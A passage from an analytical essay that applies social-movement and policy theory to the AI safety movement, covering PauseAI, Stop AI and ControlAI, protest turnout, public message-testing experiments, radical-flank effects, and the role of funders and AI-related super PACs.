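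Doug McAdam and Sidney Tarrow put more weight on **political opportunity**. Movements tend to grow when elites are divided, powerful people become allies, elections upset old alignments, or a government becomes more open or less repressive. McAdam added that people must come to believe they can change their situation.

Division among AI insiders gave PauseAI's British branch an opportunity in September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners took that estimate to Downing Street. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. Its message had changed little in three years. Reports of AI agents hacking companies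 also contributed to the surge, so it is impossible to say how much of it the division among insiders caused.

David Snow and Robert Benford studied **framing**. A movement has to explain what is wrong and who is to blame, what should be done, and why an ordinary person should help. People are more likely to accept an explanation if they trust whoever gives it and it fits their own experience. PauseAI explains all three by saying that companies are racing to build systems they can't control, that governments should agree on a pause, and that everyone's life is at stake. But nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and until recently most of the people warning about one were unknown to the public.

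Charles Tilly described what a movement has to display if politicians are to take it seriously:

| Sign of strength | What it can look like | Example from AI protests |
|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Sober behaviour, respected supporters | PauseAI's rule against breaking the law |
| Unity | Shared slogans, one demand | Several groups marching for a pause |
| Numbers | Turnout, signatures, letters | Sign-ups after the September warnings |
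| Commitment | Sacrifice, persistence, bad weather | Hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices |

These signs can conflict. Hunger strikes and arrests show commitment but may reduce numbers by putting people off, while a broad march may attract more people but show less unity. PauseAI's leaders use Tilly's list to plan their work. They think politicians learn more from how many letters they get about AI, and how much effort went into them, than from how well any one letter is argued.

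### PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI

The main activist groups agree that nobody should be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They disagree about tactics and whom to trust. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes the groups as they were in November 2025.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, and ultimately a binding international treaty. It began on the chat platform Discord and now has a presence in more than 15 countries. In late 2025 it replaced a loose leadership of about twenty people with a small paid team under Maxime Fournes, who had built up the French branch. National branches make most of their own decisions but must accept common positions and a code of conduct, and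 the international organisation can withdraw their right to use the name.

PauseAI US makes a similar demand but is a separate organisation. Its director, Holly Elmore, came from animal welfare campaigning. The group organises protests and has lately concentrated on sending volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI, they left that group because its leaders would not let them break the law. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, and in February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two others for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September he and other activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies.

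ControlAI, set up in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI company Conjecture, buys advertising, including a blimp over the Bletchley Park summit, and lobbies legislators directly, but does not organise demonstrations. Its best-known success is getting over a hundred British parliamentarians to support a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

ControlAI therefore works much like a conventional lobby group. It still fits Diani's definition of a movement participant if it shares an identity with the protesters and cooperates with them, and there is some evidence that it does. In Germany, ControlAI and PauseAI work closely together and have both attended an event at the Bundestag. PauseAI's leaders describe a division of labour in which they organise voters while groups such as ControlAI brief politicians and draft policy. Stop AI shares the cause but has less contact with the others. PauseAI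 US says it has never worked with Stop AI.

These groups and their supporters are a small social movement by Diani's definition, because they form a network, they have an opponent, and many of them organise much of their lives around the cause. One German volunteer quit a software developer job in 2026 to work for PauseAI full time, after first meeting other worried people in person at its conference in Brussels. The AI safety field as a whole is harder to call a movement, because many of its members work for the AI companies these groups oppose.

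### Whether company researchers share the activists' identity

Many safety researchers at AI companies hold the same causal beliefs as the protesters. Hubinger's estimate of the risk, for example, is consistent with PauseAI's message. The two groups also often know the same people and have read the same books, since Elmore of PauseAI US and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, both came from the effective altruism and AI safety communities.

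A collective identity also requires some agreement about who the opponents are. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complains that some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as "good guys", although all of them are in the same race. A researcher who joined Anthropic to make AI safer presumably disagrees. Elmore tells people who join AI companies that doing so is morally wrong, and some policy advocates say her criticism has become too personal for them to work with her organisation. A Stop AI protester went further in 2025, interrupting an effective altruism conference to call the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, a murderer.

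Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. A researcher who thinks a model might kill everyone may still prefer to respond by running experiments.

Most company researchers are therefore better described as potential allies of the movement than as members. This is an inference from public statements and quarrels, and a survey asking researchers which groups they feel they belong to and whether they would join a protest against their employer would be better evidence. In political opportunity theory, allies inside an opposing institution can help a movement more than extra marchers, as the September surge in sign-ups suggests. Insulting such people makes it harder for them to speak up, although the pressure may lead some to leave their jobs.

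### How many people marched

PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants, Miller and the organiser. In February 2026 PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta with the groups Pull The Plug and Mad Youth Organise. PauseAI put the turnout at 300 and called it the largest AI safety protest so far. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". PauseAI's figure is much more likely, since organisers have little reason to undercount and a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, also gives just over 300.

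PauseAI UK held its next big march in London on November 21. Anadolu reports that hundreds of people took part, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the number at around 1,000 and reports that PauseAI considered the march its largest rally. Both accounts could be right if the true figure was in the high hundreds. "Hundreds" is the safer description because Anadolu is the more established outlet and its reporter interviewed several marchers. The people it quotes were worried about extinction and loss of control.

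On December 5, several hundred people in Stockholm joined PauseAI's Swedish branch to demand a pause in AI development, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), which draws on the Swedish news service Omni. In London the same day, Mills reports, hundreds followed giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the BBC to Downing Street.

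The London march that day belongs only partly to the AI safety movement. Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug organised it, and Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, data centres and harm to marginalised groups among the reasons to march. It calls for democratic control of AI and does not mention extinction. Supporters could sign up to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. One placard read "Stop AI before it stops us", so some marchers may have worried about extinction as well. But counting all of them with PauseAI's marchers would exaggerate how many people protest about catastrophic risk.

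The crowds grew quickly, from two people to several hundred in three years, but they are still small for a capital city. Local campaigns against data centres often attract more support. At about the time of the February march, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data centre. Signing is easier than marching, but the petition shows how many people will act on a local grievance. Signing up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September was also easy, and only a small fraction of the tens of thousands who did so can have marched in November.

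### Which dangers move people to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, published a preregistered randomised trial of how different harms from AI affect people's willingness to act. The 3,467 participants, all British adults, read about harms from AI and then answered questions about what they would do. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores compare the harms with one another and are not percentages of participants who would act. By the end of the trial, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

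*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also found that extinction came last, this time in the United States. The study tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A score of zero means that people picked a message as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling.

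Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, so the results for a theme can depend heavily on the wording of a single message.

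The jobs theme came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British trial. This may reflect a difference between the countries, or between finding a message compelling and being willing to act on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people worried a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw this as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The American test also left out environmental harm, the strongest theme in Britain, so neither study shows which message is best overall. Social Change Lab had planned to run its experiments in both countries, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

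The Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the American study's authors, has also polled about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, 60% were concerned that AI would disrupt human relationships and 57% that it would affect jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60% also say they are concerned about losing control of AI. People express these concerns when asked, but they ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Politicians have more reason to respond to the issues voters rank highest.

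Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not measure any of them. It would have produced the same ranking if respondents had thought extinction was unlikely.

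All of this evidence is about what people say or do within minutes of reading a message, usually alone and at a screen. It is useful for choosing the wording of an advertisement or a petition, and the British trial is the stronger of the two because its researchers assigned readers at random and recorded at least one real action. The evidence is much less useful for predicting who will still be going to meetings a year later. McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. All of the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have been activists before.

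Averages can also mislead, because a movement does not need to recruit the average person. Britain has roughly 54 million adults, so 10,000 committed activists would be about one adult in 5,400. A sample of 3,467 would probably contain one such person or none. If the extinction message bores most people but changes the lives of a few, it could come last in every survey and still be the best way to recruit organisers. The surge in September 2026 is consistent with this, since people joined after hearing a very blunt warning about extinction. The warning also came from an Anthropic researcher and filled the news for days, which no survey can reproduce.

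Some campaigners want to use concrete harms to draw public attention, then direct it to the larger danger. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about jobs and children to create political demand for rules on AI in general, but neither experiment tested this step. Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent, because anger over the death of a teenager who had seen harmful content on social media helped to bring about a law that covers much more. But the law still deals with the same companies and the same sort of harm. Going from protecting children from chatbots to limiting the training of future models would be a larger step.

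Messages about existential risk and immediate harms don't seem to undermine one another. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

### The dispute over a mass movement

PauseAI's leaders want to build a much larger movement. At a conference they held in the European Parliament in Brussels in February 2026, a member of the parliament told them that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act. They conclude that better briefings are not enough, because politicians who already believe the argument still suffer politically for acting on it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written in September 2025 when the movement was much smaller, Leicht opposes building one because he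 thinks it would damage the support that AI safety already has.

They disagree first about **whether public support needs organising**. PauseAI's leaders say that companies can apply steady, well-funded pressure while worried citizens do not act together. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions supports them. They found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy, while organised interests had a substantial effect. Leicht's counterexample is the vote in which 99 senators struck down a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because opposition to the ban looked genuine, and that it looked genuine because no one had organised a movement on the populist right. PauseAI's part in the campaign was minor compared with Steve Bannon's. The vote shows that unorganised support can block an unpopular measure, but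 passing a law or a treaty against industry opposition takes years, and unorganised support may not last that long.

Leicht also objects that **useful policies change too fast** for a mass movement to follow. People join for a specific demand and may feel betrayed if leaders replace it. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, or around a fixed limit on computing power, its demand would soon have become unworkable. This is a strong argument against mass campaigns for technical rules, but a weaker one against PauseAI, which has kept the same simple demand since 2023 and leaves the details to policy groups. Leicht compares AI safety unfavourably with the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, which united people with different motives behind one goal. A treaty to pause AI development could be such a goal, though a movement would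 not help judge whether its terms were good.

**AI safety campaigners cannot measure whether they are reducing the risk of extinction.** Road safety campaigners could count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits as the figures changed. PauseAI can count laws, treaties and supporters, but these measure its political success rather than its effect on the risk. An apparent victory may not reduce the risk at all. For example, a company that stops releasing its best model may keep using it in secret.

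Leicht also expects **other causes to take over the movement**. He argues that because the arguments about loss of control are complicated, organisers will recruit people through concerns about jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, and these recruits will have their own demands. Later evidence gives him some support. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. At the February march in London, one participant noticed that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. PauseAI's leaders said that people at the meeting afterwards had come to support a pause on their own. The same participant remembered no such change, and said the organisers had agreed on that demand before the march.

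PauseAI's answer is that its international team approves training materials, handles major press requests and can expel a branch that abandons the common message. This should keep PauseAI itself consistent, but the team has no control over Extinction Rebellion or what the public hears. A better reply is that people angry about AI will organise anyway, as the December march in London suggests, so the choice is between a public movement with some concern for catastrophic risk and one without it.

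The remaining argument is about **astroturfing**, or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. Leicht predicted that opponents would use organised protests to discredit genuine public concern. About a year later, Eastman (2026) did so in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection about protests in San Francisco, in Poland and at an OpenAI office in Bellevue. The post shows that critics make the accusation, but because the blog is hostile to the protesters, it isn't evidence that undecided politicians believe it. The charge is also less convincing after a sudden rush of sign-ups than it would have been when most protests had a few dozen participants.

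Leicht would prefer a variety of narrow groups, each speaking for a constituency with a clear interest in AI. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Artists could campaign on copyright and workers on automation. Such groups are harder to capture, and a scandal in one would do little harm to the rest. But none of them would exist mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe, so someone else would still have to build support for the measures that cost the industry most.

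### Radical and moderate groups

Leicht's most serious worry may be that protesters will discredit the experts. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's most extreme members on the rest a **radical flank effect**. A radical group can make moderates look reasonable and give politicians a reason to deal with them, but it can also make the whole cause look dangerous.

Herbert Haines, who developed the idea of a radical flank effect in the 1980s, found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money from outside supporters as Black activism became more radical. In experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns, Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when a separate group used radical tactics, because the moderates then seemed less extreme. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

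British climate protests provide similar evidence. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 and was very unpopular. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the group nevertheless made home insulation much more prominent, and that moderate groups then won policy changes. Insulate Britain itself said that it had failed. A case like this can't show what would have happened without the roadblocks.

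Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in which people who read an article about disruptive climate protests were more likely to name the environment as one of Britain's main problems, and slightly more likely to support policies such as phasing out petrol cars. But fewer of them called themselves environmentalists, and they were no more willing to act. Disruption may therefore help a cause while making its movement less attractive to join. The trial did not measure support for moderate organisations, so it is only indirect evidence of a radical flank effect.

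In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and attacked a colleague who tried to stop him from buying weapons. It condemned him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI US issued a statement to distance itself, although the man had helped organise a PauseAI protest the year before.

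Moderates benefit most when the public can tell them apart from radicals. Leicht doubts that this will happen in AI safety, where the groups share funders and few outsiders know which group is which. Even PauseAI and PauseAI US struggle to convince people that they are separate organisations, which supports his view. PauseAI's ban on illegal action and refusal to work with violent groups should make the distinction clearer, as should the existence of ControlAI and the research institutes, which look very different from a protest.

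The evidence so far favours nonviolent disruption by a clearly separate group over violence or a movement with no radicals. But nearly all of it comes from causes that the public already understood. Someone who sees people chained to the doors of an AI company may be hearing about the danger for the first time, and may assume the protesters are typical of everyone who worries about it.

### When a movement can influence a government

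Movement theory predicts that organised groups gain influence when they are ready for an opportunity they did not create. A shock such as a serious accident or a warning from inside the industry makes new people willing to join, but organisers need local groups and trained volunteers to keep them. PauseAI had some of this capacity in September 2026, but had been short of money for months. If most of the people who signed up that month have left a year later, resource mobilisation theory would attribute this more to a lack of organisers than to a lack of concern.

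The movement also needs a demand that supporters can repeat and a politician can grant. William Gamson, another sociologist, distinguished two kinds of success. Officials may accept a group as a legitimate voice, or they may give it what it wants. PauseAI has begun to achieve the first. In Australia, a member of parliament offered a meeting in response to a single letter from a volunteer. But politicians give up almost nothing by offering meetings, and groups often get them without any change in policy.

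Activists may also have little time. Miller takes hope from Britain's campaign against the slave trade, which overcame large economic interests. The campaign began in 1787 and took twenty years to end the trade, and slavery lasted in the empire for decades more. Activists who expect AGI within a few years would need to move much faster, so they depend more on sudden events than the abolitionists did.

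Geography is a further obstacle. The recent marches with the clearest reports of turnout were in London and Stockholm, while the companies building the most advanced models are mostly in the United States and China. PauseAI has no organised presence in China, where the authorities would probably not tolerate street protests against a national priority. European governments can press for international talks, but Britain did so with barely any protest movement when it hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023. A movement should matter more where leaders must choose between voters and a powerful industry, and most of those choices about advanced AI will be made in Washington.

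## Where funders fit in each framework

PauseAI was short of money in 2026, although donors gave more to AI safety that year than ever before. Most of that money went to research organisations and to programmes that train people for them. In Haas's theory of epistemic communities, a large donor can threaten the independence of experts. The other three frameworks treat donors as ordinary participants in politics.

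### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals seem to exclude grants for policy work.

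Its largest recent grants are for technical research, but it has also given large sums to think tanks, as Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) documented.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million (2026) | A new organisation for alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million (two grants, by 2021) | A think tank on technology policy |
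| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years (2026) | Research on alignment and on controlling AI systems |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years (2026) | Data and benchmarks on AI progress |
| RAND | $15.5 million (2023) | Research on advanced AI and biosecurity |

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the main funders with estimates of their giving. The estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70%. For 2026 they add up to almost $1.8 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to a little over half. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because some funders give through others.

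Two other funders account for most of the change. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. The field is therefore becoming less dependent on one couple's fortune, but its third-largest funder will probably be a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

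A few people make most of these decisions. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the founder, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. It wants to move fast because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years. It also looks for people to start organisations it thinks should exist, so it helps decide what the field works on as well as who gets paid.

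### Expert independence and the Horizon fellowships

In Haas's framework, experts have influence because officials believe their advice follows from their analysis. Outside money does not disqualify them, as his example of the chemical companies' atmospheric scientists shows. But officials may discount advice if they suspect a donor chose the conclusion, or chose the experts because they had already reached it.

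Money also makes the withdrawal test harder to pass. A researcher who came to think that AI systems were unlikely to escape human control would have to say so to governments, and perhaps also to the foundation that pays for research on the danger. Academic scientists depend on grants too, but many can apply to several public agencies. An AI safety group that loses Coefficient Giving's support has few other sources of as much money.

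In the best-known attempt to trace this money into government, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. By late 2023 Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Other current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

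Politico also found that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had drafted a licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients of one email to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said Alstott made that request because the proposal was not yet final.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial and personal ties to Moskovitz and his foundation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, suspected an attempt to hide who was behind them.

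Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Other nonprofits fund similar fellowships, which a 1970 law allows. Open Philanthropy said it was not actively involved in choosing or placing fellows. It also argued that rules on the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare their smaller competitors. RAND said no funder could influence its findings. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions, and Young's office said its fellow had only limited involvement in AI policy.

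The replies on selection are not entirely convincing. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. However, the claim that licensing would serve Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the public opposition of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said licensing "looks like picking winners".

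The investigation established that one funder had paid for people in many of the offices where Congress was discussing AI, but it had much less evidence that they changed anything. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fear of AI, but Congress did not adopt licensing. Haas's approach would call for checking whether offices dropped certain options after a fellow arrived, and whether similar offices without fellows dropped the same ones. Even this comparison could mislead, because a senator who was already worried about AI had more reason to take a fellow.

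### Money as a coalition resource

In the advocacy coalition framework, experts can be paid and still count as full members. Money is one of six coalition resources, and it can help to buy some of the others, such as research and skilled leadership. The Horizon fellowships brought people with useful information close to those with legal authority. Raji complained to Politico that the effective altruists were "much more coordinated" than the civil rights groups on her side, which is almost what Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith meant by a strong coalition.

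A shared funder doesn't prove that two groups coordinate. Redwood Research and CSET could both take Coefficient Giving's money without discussing a bill with each other. A grant also doesn't show that a donor and a recipient share policy core beliefs. Open Philanthropy told Politico that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

Coordination is easier to see in the 2026 elections, where two networks of super PACs spent money on opposite sides. A super PAC is an American committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First favors stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

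The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White. The total for Public First adds the figures in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), which each cover one of its two arms. Citation Needed's *Public First* gives the group's spending on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

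| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total election spending by early December 2026 | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Spending on Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent nonprofit |

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on House and Senate races, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Other committees and different ways of counting presumably explain the remaining $15 million. Meta has its own committees, and an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed two with a combined $65 million that were still inactive in the middle of the year.

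The two networks raised similar amounts. Leading the Future's super PACs reported $80.8 million, while Public First's parent nonprofit said in June that it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Neither figure fully measures election funding, because Leading the Future also has an affiliated nonprofit that need not name its donors, and Public First's parent can spend money on things other than elections. Anthropic stipulated that its donation could not go to election campaigns, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The condition may matter less than it seems, because a donation that pays for a nonprofit's other work can free more of its remaining funds for candidates.

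These totals are a poor guide to influence. Public First spent half its money on Bores, who lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Money spent on a candidate certain to win can buy goodwill but does not change who sits in Congress.

Whether the two networks are rivals depends on how one classifies them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts both as industry money and reports that AI companies, their executives and their investors had given over $180 million to groups of this kind. Citation Needed writes that Public First "claims" to want stronger regulation, while Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, labels it "pro-safety". Under the advocacy coalition framework, the two networks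 are opponents because they disagree about whether the state should restrict AI developers. The framework does not require a coalition's money to come from outside the industry.

### Donors as conscience constituents

Keck and Sikkink expect the foundations in an advocacy network to give because they share its values. McCarthy and Zald's more specific term for such donors is **conscience constituents**, who contribute to a movement but do not stand to benefit directly if it succeeds. White northerners who sent money to civil rights groups in the American South are the usual example. Beneficiary constituents, such as Black southerners who wanted to vote, contribute to a cause that would improve their own lives.

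AI safety donors only partly fit the term "conscience constituent". If AI might kill everyone, Moskovitz would benefit from preventing that as much as anybody else. He fits the term better when he pays for work on harms that would fall mainly on others, such as future generations.

Some donors may also gain or lose financially. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who is another major funder of AI safety, both invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz has promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that Public First's lead committee raised, according to the donors listed in Transformer's *Public First* (2026). Stricter rules would cost their employer money but might hurt its rivals more. The filings cannot show whether the employees gave out of conscience, self-interest or both.

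McCarthy and Zald thought conscience constituents could be fickle, because they tend to care about many causes and can move to another. They also expected tension in organisations that combined these supporters with people who stood to benefit directly. This tension may grow in AI safety as it recruits people who fear for their jobs or their children, since its largest donors mostly want to prevent a catastrophe.

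A related claim is that **foundations steer movements towards professional, moderate forms**. A foundation can do this without giving orders, by choosing applicants with budgets, trained staff and cautious plans. Applicants who know this may drop anything they expect the foundation to dislike. American law adds to the pressure by barring private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying.

Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) found that foundations gave little to the Black civil rights movement until protest was well under way, and then gave mostly to professional organisations. The money strengthened the part of the movement that relied on lawyers and staff, but it did not create the movement. Megan Ming Francis (2019) went further in her study of the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation of the 1920s. She argued that a left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, used its grants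 to move the NAACP's attention from lynching to education. But James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP, also sat on the fund's board, so the NAACP may have influenced the fund too.

AI safety funding followed a similar pattern at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The people these donors supported later worked in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sees a risk that many in the field are "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

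Some donors now pay for mass persuasion as well. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI pays YouTube creators, and one of the videos it sponsored got 1.6 million views when all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 combined. Research still gets far more money. Redwood Research's latest grant is worth about thirty times as much per year as the institute's media budget.

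This gap is consistent with steering, but donors may simply think that research does more good. Not all of them want moderate policies. The funder bulletin lists speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. A donor can hold radical views and still prefer to fund formally run organisations.

### Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies

Some critics think that people working on AI safety ultimately serve the industry they worry about. Kayser-Bril makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. Tobacco companies used to fight regulation by asking for more research on existing harms. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a better method in 2023, when politicians were discussing discrimination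 and deepfakes and European legislators were negotiating the AI Act. By talking about extinction, the executives made present harms look small and presented themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

The timing provides some support for the view that the warnings were meant to prevent regulation. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril also notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models but did not observe one. This is weaker evidence of bad faith, since an executive who sincerely wanted everyone to stop might still refuse to stop alone. If the warnings were meant to prevent regulation, they did not entirely work, because the final AI Act contained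 duties for the most capable general-purpose models that the Commission's original proposal had lacked.

Companies have since fought many of the rules proposed by people worried about extinction. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI also lobbied against the milder SB 53, saying it preferred uniform federal rules. OpenAI's president and his wife are among the largest donors to Leading the Future. If talk of existential risk still helped companies avoid regulation, these donors would have little reason to spend so much to defeat a candidate like Bores.

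The argument works better for a company that could gain an advantage over its competitors. Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse SB 53. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to get laws that would bury start-ups in paperwork. His accusation is similar to AlgorithmWatch's, though their politics differ. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, objects that a clever plan to capture regulators would probably not antagonize the federal government. SB 53 also applies to Anthropic itself.

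Zeff also reports that after Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit mission, several nonprofits opposed the company's restructuring too, and Encode filed a brief supporting his case. OpenAI then subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits for their communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode for communications about its support for SB 53. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the nonprofits' criticism had raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

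A political scientist studying advocacy coalitions would ask the same two questions but could not compel anyone to answer. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI noted that much of the AI safety field also criticises Musk's company xAI, which makes it unlikely that Musk directs the field.

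The subpoenas and lobbying are good evidence that OpenAI does not regard these groups as allies. A weaker version of AlgorithmWatch's claim could still be true, in which sincere warnings about extinction helped companies for a time by distracting legislators who might otherwise have dealt with bias or surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such distraction among ordinary readers, but nobody has run a comparable test on legislators.

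### Whether funding creates agreement

People funded by the same donor may share beliefs for several reasons. They may adopt the donor's opinions, or the donor may choose people who already agree. A donor can also change which opinions are common in a field without changing anyone's mind, because funded people stay and publish while others find different work.

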